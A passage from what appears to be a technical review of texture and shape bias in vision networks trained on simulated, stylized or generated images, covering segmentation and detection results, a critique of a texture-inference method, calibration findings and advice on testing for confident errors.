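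They also tried stylization, using the AdaIN method behind Stylized-ImageNet. They either repainted the whole image in the style of one painting, or divided it into Voronoi cells and gave each cell a fixed chance of being repainted in its own style. The tables show accuracy on unaltered real images, with the cue-decomposition score in brackets. "Re-textured and partly stylized" means they re-textured each image and then repainted about a quarter of its eight cells.

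| Interior training images | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 32.0 (0.296) | 49.2 (0.394) | 56.8 (0.399) |
| Re-textured | 35.2 (0.490) | 54.0 (0.562) | 58.2 (0.549) |
| Fully stylized | 29.7 (0.513) | 54.3 (0.637) | 62.0 (0.595) |
| Re-textured and partly stylized | 43.9 (0.508) | 56.8 (0.531) | 60.1 (0.517) |
| Real | 75.1 (0.620) | 81.7 (0.489) | 82.9 (0.410) |

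| Street training images | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer | Mask2Former |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 21.6 (0.430) | 28.1 (0.301) | 59.0 (0.601) |
| Re-textured | 45.0 (0.390) | 41.8 (0.470) | 55.3 (0.668) |
| Fully stylized | 41.6 (0.437) | 40.5 (0.516) | 61.9 (0.684) |
| Re-textured and partly stylized | 50.4 (0.388) | 42.0 (0.487) | 57.2 (0.564) |
| Real | 67.0 (0.371) | 62.6 (0.431) | 73.5 (0.537) |

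DeepLabV3+ had the largest gain on streets, rising from 21.6 to 50.4, which closed 63.6% of the gap to training on real images. On car interiors, the best version of each network closed between 20% and 28% of the gap. These figures are probably slightly optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of many versions using the same real images they used to report the results.

For car interiors, every change to the simulated images raised the score, but not always the accuracy. Full stylization raised DeepLabV3+'s score from 0.296 to 0.513 but lowered its accuracy by two points. Mask2Former was by far the most accurate when trained on real images, yet its score of 0.410 was lower than that of every version trained on re-textured or stylized images.

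On streets, the best DeepLabV3+ scored lower than the simulated baseline (0.388 against 0.430), although its accuracy had more than doubled. Its results rose from 11.6 to 21.3 on smoothed images and from 3.2 to 7.1 on shuffled ones, so it made better use of shape, but its use of real texture improved proportionally more.

Re-texturing improved all three networks on car interiors, but on streets it lowered Mask2Former's accuracy by almost four points, contrary to Stillger and colleagues' statement that it improved all three. Every version that combined re-texturing with stylization also left Mask2Former below the baseline on streets, and only stylization without re-texturing improved it. Mask2Former was already much more accurate than the other two networks after training on game frames, so it probably had less to gain from training on near-infrared surfaces.

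### Which classes gained

In car interiors, the largest gains were on seats. With DeepLabV3+, the score for backrests rose from 13.8 to 65.9, for seat pads from 12.9 to 40.7 and for seat belts from 18.6 to 43.9. SegFormer improved most on child seats, from 10.9 to 35.1. Results on small objects were mixed. The score for glasses fell from 39.8 to 30.8 with DeepLabV3+ but rose from 48.9 to 60.9 with Mask2Former. Stillger and colleagues interpret the gains on seats as a sign of reduced texture bias, since seats have a regular shape and differ between simulated and real images mainly in their surface.

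The street results fit that explanation less well. With DeepLabV3+, scores rose from 27.0 to 84.7 for road, from 12.5 to 72.8 for vegetation and from 51.2 to 87.3 for sky. Vegetation and sky have no fixed outline. Leaves reflect near-infrared light strongly, so they look bright to the test camera, a brightness that ordinary game frames don't show. Much of the gain on streets probably came from learning how real surfaces look in near-infrared.

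Tests on distorted interior images also suggest a general improvement more than a switch from texture to shape. A network that had switched should be more accurate under noise but less accurate under warping, because warping bends outlines and keeps local texture. The most robust DeepLabV3+ was more accurate than the network trained on real images under both noise (70.8% versus 21.5%) and elastic warping (60.8% versus 19.1%).

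### Stylizing real street photographs

Stylization has a different effect when the training and test images come from the same source. Hamscher and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ from scratch on 2,975 Cityscapes photographs and tested it on 500 others. To stylize a photograph, they divided it into 16 cells and repainted some or all of the cells.

| Cells repainted | Cue-decomposition score | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy, texture smoothed | Accuracy, shape shuffled |
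|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 74.4 | 19.9 | 29.8 |
| About a quarter | 0.61 | 71.9 | 25.5 | 23.3 |
| About half | 0.66 | 71.1 | 28.5 | 20.8 |
| All | 0.79 | 63.4 | 41.4 | 15.9 |

The higher score here reflects a real improvement in using shape, since accuracy on smoothed images doubled. Accuracy fell by almost half on shuffled images and by 11 points on ordinary photographs. Repainting half of the cells produced more than half of the rise in the score, with a loss of about three points.

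Stylization hurt rare classes most. The road class fell only from 98.0 to 96.8, but train fell from 64.7 to 35.0 and motorcycle from 59.7 to 33.9. SegFormer's score started higher, at 0.65, and rose to 0.81 when the researchers repainted each photograph in a single style, but its accuracy fell from 67.8 to 59.2.

The stylized networks were also more robust to noise, blur and similar damage. DeepLabV3+ kept 54% of its accuracy on damaged photographs after full stylization, compared with 27% after ordinary training. Texture in the Cityscapes training photographs closely matches texture in the test photographs, so a network that doesn't use it loses accuracy. Video game textures match those of real streets much less closely, which may be why stylization raised accuracy for most of the networks trained on simulated images.

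### Simulated driving video redrawn by a generator

Newer methods redraw whole driving videos from a simulator. In *NeuralSRender*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video diffusion model to turn scenes from CARLA, an open driving simulator, into realistic footage. For each frame, the model receives the simulator's maps of depth, surface direction, surface colour, metallic shine and roughness. The researchers trained new networks on the resulting videos and tested them on real images without further training on real driving data. YOLOv8 detected objects in nuImages, and SegFormer labelled Cityscapes photographs. The detection score below is average precision, counting a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half.

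| Training video | Detection score | Segmentation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CARLA video | 35.1 | 32.4 |
| Redrawn from depth | 30.9 | 37.4 |
| Redrawn from edges | 37.4 | 35.2 |
| Redrawn from surface colour | 38.1 | 37.6 |
| Redrawn from all five maps | 40.6 | 40.8 |

Segmentation improved with every redrawn version, even when the generator received only depth and had to invent all the surfaces. Detection got worse with depth alone, perhaps because the generator drew some objects wrongly. The best result came from the version with the most information about both geometry and materials. Better texture, better preserved shape or both could explain this, but the researchers did not test which cue the networks used.

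Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separate geometry from appearance more strictly in *DriveCtrl*. Their generator takes layout and movement from depth maps, and visual style from an unrelated photograph and a text prompt. During training, they paired each video with a random photograph so that the generator would not copy the photograph's layout. The same simulated drive could therefore appear with many different surfaces, much like a photograph repainted in different styles.

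That would let a researcher train one network on drives that always have the same look and another on the same drives with varied surfaces, then compare their cue-decomposition scores. The Cityscapes averages from Hamscher and colleagues would already supply s and t. No one appears to have published such a test for networks trained on generated driving video, including video from world models, which predict how a scene will develop.

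## Confident errors on real objects with unusual textures

A shape-bias score is based on the labels a network chooses for artificial pictures. Developers usually have a more practical concern, that a network will confidently mislabel a real object because its surface is unusual. Networks trained on photographs lose accuracy on such objects. In one test, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 83.9% on ordinary photographs to 67.6% on objects with unusual textures. No one appears to have run a comparable test on a classifier trained only on generated images. The closest evidence is about calibration, and it mostly favours networks trained on photographs.

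### Inferring a texture from the network's output

Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, looked for texture bias in ordinary photographs instead of cue-conflict images. They began with 362,880 synthetic pictures of 56 kinds of texture, such as "waffled", "striped" and "scaly". An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 assigned each picture to one of its 1,000 object classes. It was over 96% confident in its label for more than 25,000 of them, about 7%, so a texture alone can sometimes be enough for a confident answer.

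From these labels they calculated a Texture Association Value (TAV) for every pair of texture and object class:

TAV = P(class | texture) × (1 − H_texture) × P(texture | class) × (1 − H_class)

The first probability is the share of a texture's pictures that the network put in the class. The second is the share of the pictures in that class that have the texture. H is entropy, a measure of how widely the labels or textures spread, so the two bracketed factors reduce the value of a texture that leads to many classes, or a class that attracts many textures. Suppose the network labels 400 of 1,000 waffled pictures "waffle iron", and gives only 100 other pictures that label. The probabilities are 0.4 and 0.8. If the bracketed factors are 0.5 and 0.7, the TAV is 0.112. (The factors only work this way if the entropies lie between 0 and 1, and the published formula omits the scaling that would ensure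 this.)

To assign a texture to a photograph, Hoak and colleagues compared the network's 1,000 class probabilities for it, p, with each texture's row of 1,000 TAVs:

similarity to texture i = (p · TAV_i) / (‖p‖ × ‖TAV_i‖)

The method assigns the photograph the texture that produces the most similar response in the network. It never examines the pixels directly, so it assumes that a photograph contains a texture if the network responds to both similarly.

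Hoak and colleagues tested eight networks on the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set. They called the most frequent texture in each class its dominant texture. Accuracy was up to about 66 percentage points lower on photographs that lacked the dominant texture of their true class. Confidence was up to 40 points lower on photographs that lacked the dominant texture of the class the network chose.

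Hoak and colleagues then examined ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 real photographs that ImageNet-trained networks tend to misclassify with high confidence. More than 90% had a texture other than the dominant one for their true class. In up to 60%, the texture matched the wrong class the network had chosen and not the true one. They concluded that texture bias explains these confident mistakes.

### How much the method builds in

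The method infers the texture from the same output whose errors it is meant to explain. When a network is almost certain of class j, p is close to 1 for that class and 0 for the rest, and the similarity reduces to

similarity to texture i ≈ TAV_ij / ‖TAV_i‖

The photograph now affects the texture only through j. If the network labels two photographs "honeycomb" with near certainty, both receive the same texture, even if one of them shows a wire fence.

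At least some of the accuracy gap between photographs with and without their class's dominant texture arises because textures are assigned from the network's own probabilities. A ResNet-50 labels about three quarters of the validation photographs correctly, so a class's dominant texture comes mainly from correct answers. When the network mislabels a photograph, it gives another class the highest probability, and the photograph is often assigned another texture. The photographs counted as lacking the dominant texture will therefore include many of the errors, whatever caused them. The confidence gap has a similar problem, because a class's most confident predictions all receive one texture, while less confident ones can receive several.

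The problem is most serious for ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-50 scored 0.00% because the collectors kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. The assigned texture can then match the true class only if that class shares a texture with the network's wrong answer. If the 1,000 classes were spread evenly over 56 textures, two random classes would share one about 2% of the time. A mismatch above 90% is therefore roughly what the method would produce for any set of misclassified photographs. A good control would be to run the method on photographs that the network misclassified because they were dark or blurred. If the mismatch were also about 90%, the ImageNet-A figure would be weak evidence about texture.

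Hoak and colleagues checked the assigned textures against human judgement. Ten graduate students each viewed 200 validation photographs and chose the best match from four textures, one assigned by the method and three picked at random. They chose the assigned texture 61% of the time, against 25% expected from guessing. Agreement was above 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". For some photographs of snakes, the method had assigned "flecked" but the students chose "swirly", apparently because of the coiled body.

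The 61% shows that the method often finds a texture that is present in the image. But the students judged ordinary photographs, which the network mostly classifies correctly, and not ImageNet-A, where the network is wrong and the textures are in dispute. Even if a network recognised a dog by its outline, the method could assign "hairy", because hairy pictures tend to receive dog labels, and a student would agree.

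Texture probably causes some of these errors, and the photographs offer some independent support for this. Hoak and colleagues show several from ImageNet-A that the ResNet-50 labelled "honeycomb", and their surfaces look alike. But we can't tell from the 90% figure how many of the errors texture causes. A better test would have people name the texture without seeing the network's answer.

### Photographs whose textures people judged

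*ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to that test. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of its class and marked which of 16 properties differed, such as pose, background, colour or texture. A sheared sheep, for example, has an unusual texture. The annotators marked texture on 878 photographs, and it was the main difference in 283.

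The researchers then calculated an error ratio for each property:

error ratio = error rate on photographs with the property / error rate on all photographs

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy had error rates between 2.02 and 2.11 times its overall rate for texture, occlusion and unusual subtypes of a class. It misclassified about a third of the photographs whose main difference from typical pictures was texture. Texture was also among the properties most closely linked to errors across some 2,200 models. Because people judged the textures, this result avoids the circularity in Hoak and colleagues' method. However, the typical pictures were the ones a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and some of the errors may come from wrong ImageNet labels, which were also more common for the properties with higher model error rates.

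A more direct test uses objects with unusual textures. For *OOD-CV-v2*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched the web for phrases such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman" and kept photographs in which only one property was unusual. The dataset includes 1,382 photographs with unusual textures in ten classes, including 302 chairs, 294 dining tables and 111 sofas. The researchers cropped each photograph to the object, which removes much of the background. They fine-tuned ImageNet-trained networks on ordinary photographs of the same classes, using several kinds of augmentation, including AugMix, which blends a photograph with altered copies of itself, and PixMix, which blends it with fractals and similar patterns.

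| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy, ordinary photographs | Accuracy, unusual textures |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.9% | 67.6% |
| With stylized photographs | 81.2% | 68.3% |
| With AugMix | 84.5% | 67.1% |
| With PixMix | 85.3% | 67.9% |

Stylized training improved results on unusual textures by 0.7 points, hardly more than the variation between repeated runs (0.4 points), and worsened them on ordinary photographs by 2.7. The gain is far smaller than the effect of stylized training on the cue-conflict score, so a large rise in shape bias may bring little benefit on real objects. But Zhao and colleagues did not measure shape bias, and their networks started from ordinary ImageNet weights.

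Unusual textures were not especially harmful. Accuracy was 68.7% for unusual shapes and 65.1% for unusual surroundings. It was much lower for combinations, at 47.1% for an unusual texture with an unusual pose.

Neither study measured how confident the networks were when they made these mistakes, and neither did *Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ten of the 16 cue-conflict classes, then gave it 300 images that combined a shape from the other six classes with a texture from the ten. The network had no correct label to choose, so low confidence would have been the only useful warning. It chose the texture's class on 70.33% of these images, and a vision transformer did so on 54.67%. The researchers scored the labels but not the probabilities, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes a confidence threshold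 would have caught.

### Unusual textures drawn by a generator

The closest test involving generated training images also used generated test images. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate images of objects with unusual backgrounds, materials and textures, from prompts such as "A knitted backpack". A large CLIP model mistook a freckled spatula for a measuring cup, but it correctly identified 94.0% of the objects with unusual textures, compared with 74.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

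The final test is much harder because Zhang and colleagues kept only images that several chosen models misclassified and that people confirmed as valid. Its 4,835 images include 498 that vary the texture. A ResNet-101 recognised 13.7% of these 498, but that score mainly reflects the selection, so it can't be used to estimate how often unusual textures cause a network to misclassify objects.

Zhang and colleagues also compared several ResNet-50 networks on the full test. One trained on stylized photographs scored 8.8%, below the ordinary network's 10.2%. They then fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on ImageNet photographs plus either more ImageNet photographs or generated images that the chosen models had classified correctly.

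| Extra training pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 59.8% | 24.8% | 10.4% |
| Generated images | 56.6% | 26.1% | 27.9% |

The large gain on ImageNet-D may come partly from the network having trained on images from Stable Diffusion, which also generated the test images. On ObjectNet's real photographs, the gain was only 1.3 points, and it cannot be attributed to texture because ObjectNet also varies other properties. The network was trained on photographs as well, so neither result shows how a classifier trained only on generated images would perform.

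### Calibration of networks trained on generated images

Singh and colleagues measured the confidence of classifiers trained on generated images, though not on objects selected for their texture. They calculated calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, on ordinary ImageNet photographs, ImageNet-R (which contains drawings and cartoons) and ImageNet-A. Most of the models trained on generated images were reasonably calibrated on the ordinary photographs and, to some extent, on ImageNet-R. All the models were rather poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, but those trained on photographs were generally better.

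Calibration error on ImageNet-A almost directly measures misplaced confidence. If a network gets every photograph wrong, its accuracy in every bin is zero, so its calibration error equals its average confidence. The filtering of ImageNet-A can't explain the advantage of models trained on real images, because the collectors chose photographs that fooled such a model. Singh and colleagues suggest that the noise in real photographs helps. Other explanations are possible, including the higher accuracy of most of the real-trained models. Because ImageNet-A's photographs are difficult for many reasons, the result is only indirect evidence about textures.

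The researchers also tested whether low confidence could flag pictures unlike those in ImageNet, such as scenes and wildlife photographs from other collections. The first score in the table is the chance that a random ImageNet photograph receives higher confidence than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing would score 0.5. The second score measures how many unfamiliar photographs pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of ImageNet photographs pass.

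| Model | Training images | Separation score | Unfamiliar pictures that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Photographs | 0.86 | 60% |
| SynResNet50 | Generated | 0.70 | 86% |
| ViT-B | Photographs | 0.84 | 59% |
| SynViT-B | Generated | 0.74 | 76% |
| MoCo v3 | Photographs | 0.87 | 55% |
| SynCLR | Generated | 0.88 | 48% |
| CLIP | Photographs | 0.76 | 79% |
| SynCLIP | Generated | 0.72 | 76% |

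Confidence was clearly a less reliable sign of errors in the two supervised networks trained on generated images than in their counterparts trained on real images. This was true of SynViT-B even though it had a much higher shape bias than ViT-B. SynCLR did about as well as the best models trained on real images, though its classification layer was trained on real photographs, which may have helped.

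A more controlled comparison is between ViT-B networks that each trained on 16 million Stable Diffusion images, but with different prompts. Singh and colleagues do not name the test set for the networks' calibration errors, but the reported accuracies match those on ImageNet.

| Prompts | Shape bias | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP templates | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Class names | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
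| Captions | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

The network with the lowest shape bias was the best calibrated. Calibration follows accuracy rather than shape bias. In the published figures for all twelve networks in the series, trained on 1 million to 16 million images, calibration error has a correlation of about −0.96 with accuracy and only about 0.07 with shape bias.

One possible reason is that the networks' confidence hardly varied. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error is its average confidence minus its accuracy. The three networks in the table would then have average confidences of 78%, 79% and 76%, so the prompts would have changed accuracy but hardly changed confidence. However, calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the networks might instead have been underconfident. Publishing their average confidence would settle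 this.

Accuracy explains the CLIP results less easily. At 371 million images, the version trained on real images and the version trained on a mix of real and generated images were equally accurate, but the mixed version was more shape-biased and had a lower calibration error (0.11 against 0.14). The version trained only on generated images was also more shape-biased than the one trained on real images, but its calibration error was slightly worse, at 0.16. Adding real images to the generated ones therefore seems to help calibration more than raising shape bias does.

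Newer results from medicine are also mixed. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) reports that models trained on generated images estimated risk more accurately for pneumonia and kidney stones than models trained on real images. On other tasks, models trained only on generated images generally overestimated risk. The study does not test unusual textures, but it is a reason not to assume that a calibration result from one task will hold for others.

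### Equal shape bias, different confidence

Shape bias depends only on which class has the highest probability, so a network's confidence can change a great deal while its shape bias stays the same. The softmax function can include a constant T, called the temperature:

probability of class k = exp(z_k / T) / sum over all classes of exp(z / T)

Here z is the raw number for a class. Suppose a network classifies a cat with elephant skin among 16 classes, and the raw numbers are 4 for "elephant", 3 for "cat" and 0 for the other 14. Its confidence in "elephant" is 62% at temperature T = 1, 29% at T = 2 and 88% at T = 0.5. The network answers "elephant" each time, so its shape-bias score does not change. Developers adjust T after training to improve calibration, a method called temperature scaling.

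An invented example shows why the difference matters. Models C and D each classify 100 photographs of real objects whose usual surfaces have been replaced with those of other classes. Both label 40 by shape, 40 by texture and 20 as something else, so both have a shape bias of 50% and an accuracy of 40%. Each model assigns one confidence level to half the photographs and a lower level to the other half.

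| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence on the first 50 (30 correct) | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence on the other 50 (10 correct) | 30% | 85% |
| Calibration error | 5 points | 50 points |
| Errors made with at least 80% confidence | 0 | 60 |

If a person checks every answer below 80% confidence, they will review all 100 of model C's answers and none of model D's. Model C therefore saves no work on these objects, but none of its mistakes go unchecked, while 60 of model D's do.

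Large comparisons of existing networks also find no simple rule. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) measured nine properties of 326 image classifiers. Calibration error had a statistically significant correlation with only three of the others, one of which was shape bias. The table gives averages for matched groups of models. The paper's calibration figure combines ECE with a related measure, so it is much smaller than the errors Singh and colleagues report and can't be compared with them.

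| Change in the models | Shape bias | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary to adversarial training | 0.29 to 0.72 | 0.0056 to 0.0068 |
| Ordinary to vision-language models | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.0044 to 0.0337 |
| Convolutional networks, smaller to larger ImageNet | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.0048 to 0.0026 |
| Ordinary to self-supervised, with a new last layer | 0.34 to 0.40 | 0.0047 to 0.0029 |

Shape bias rose in all four cases, but calibration got worse in the first two and better in the last two. The change for adversarial training was only weakly significant. The vision-language models were by far the worst calibrated, despite a large gain in shape bias. So a correlation across many models is a poor guide to the effect of a single change in training. Hesse and colleagues note that a higher shape bias isn't always better, since some applications need texture. None of their matched comparisons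 included generated training images, and they measured calibration on ordinary ImageNet classification, not on objects with unusual textures.

### What a deployer should measure

Someone who plans to use a classifier should test it on photographs of real objects from the intended setting. The test should pair each object that has an unusual surface with one of the same class that has an ordinary surface, in a similar pose and place. The difference in scores between the two sets then mostly reflects texture. Without the ordinary objects for comparison, a low score might come from poor lighting or an unfamiliar background.

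People should decide which textures are unusual before anyone runs the network, and check that they agree with each other. Inferring the texture from the network's output would repeat the problem in Hoak and colleagues' method. Kim and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They found a kappa of 0.29 for the textures in the cue-conflict images and 0.79 for their own texture pictures.

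For each set, the most useful figure is the number of wrong answers above the confidence threshold that the system will use in practice. The tester should also count the correct answers below the threshold, because a network can avoid confident errors by giving every answer low confidence, as model C did. Average confidence minus accuracy is also worth reporting, because its sign shows whether the network is overconfident. ECE is less reliable on a small test set, where some bins hold only a few pictures.

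A few dozen photographs can reveal a serious problem but can't rule one out. If a network makes no confident errors on n independent photographs, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true rate of such errors is about 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 photographs and about 0.2% for 1,382, the size of the texture set of Zhao and colleagues.

To compare training on generated images with training on photographs, a tester should keep the network and training recipe the same and repeat the training several times. The tester should also adjust each network's temperature on a separate set of ordinary photographs before the test. Otherwise, one network may look worse only because it is overconfident on all images, which is easy to correct. Only the extra confident errors that remain on the unusual objects after this adjustment matter here.

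Once confident errors have been found, measuring shape bias is useful for finding their cause. If the network usually mistakes the objects for a class with the same texture, more varied textures in the training images might help. If its confident errors are scattered over unrelated classes, it probably fails to recognise the objects for another reason. This check would also help decide between the two predictions about poor generated textures, because a network that had learned to rely on outlines should rarely confuse classes that share a texture. The test should also include some objects with surfaces copied from generated pictures, to catch a network that relies on a generator's version of a texture such as fur.
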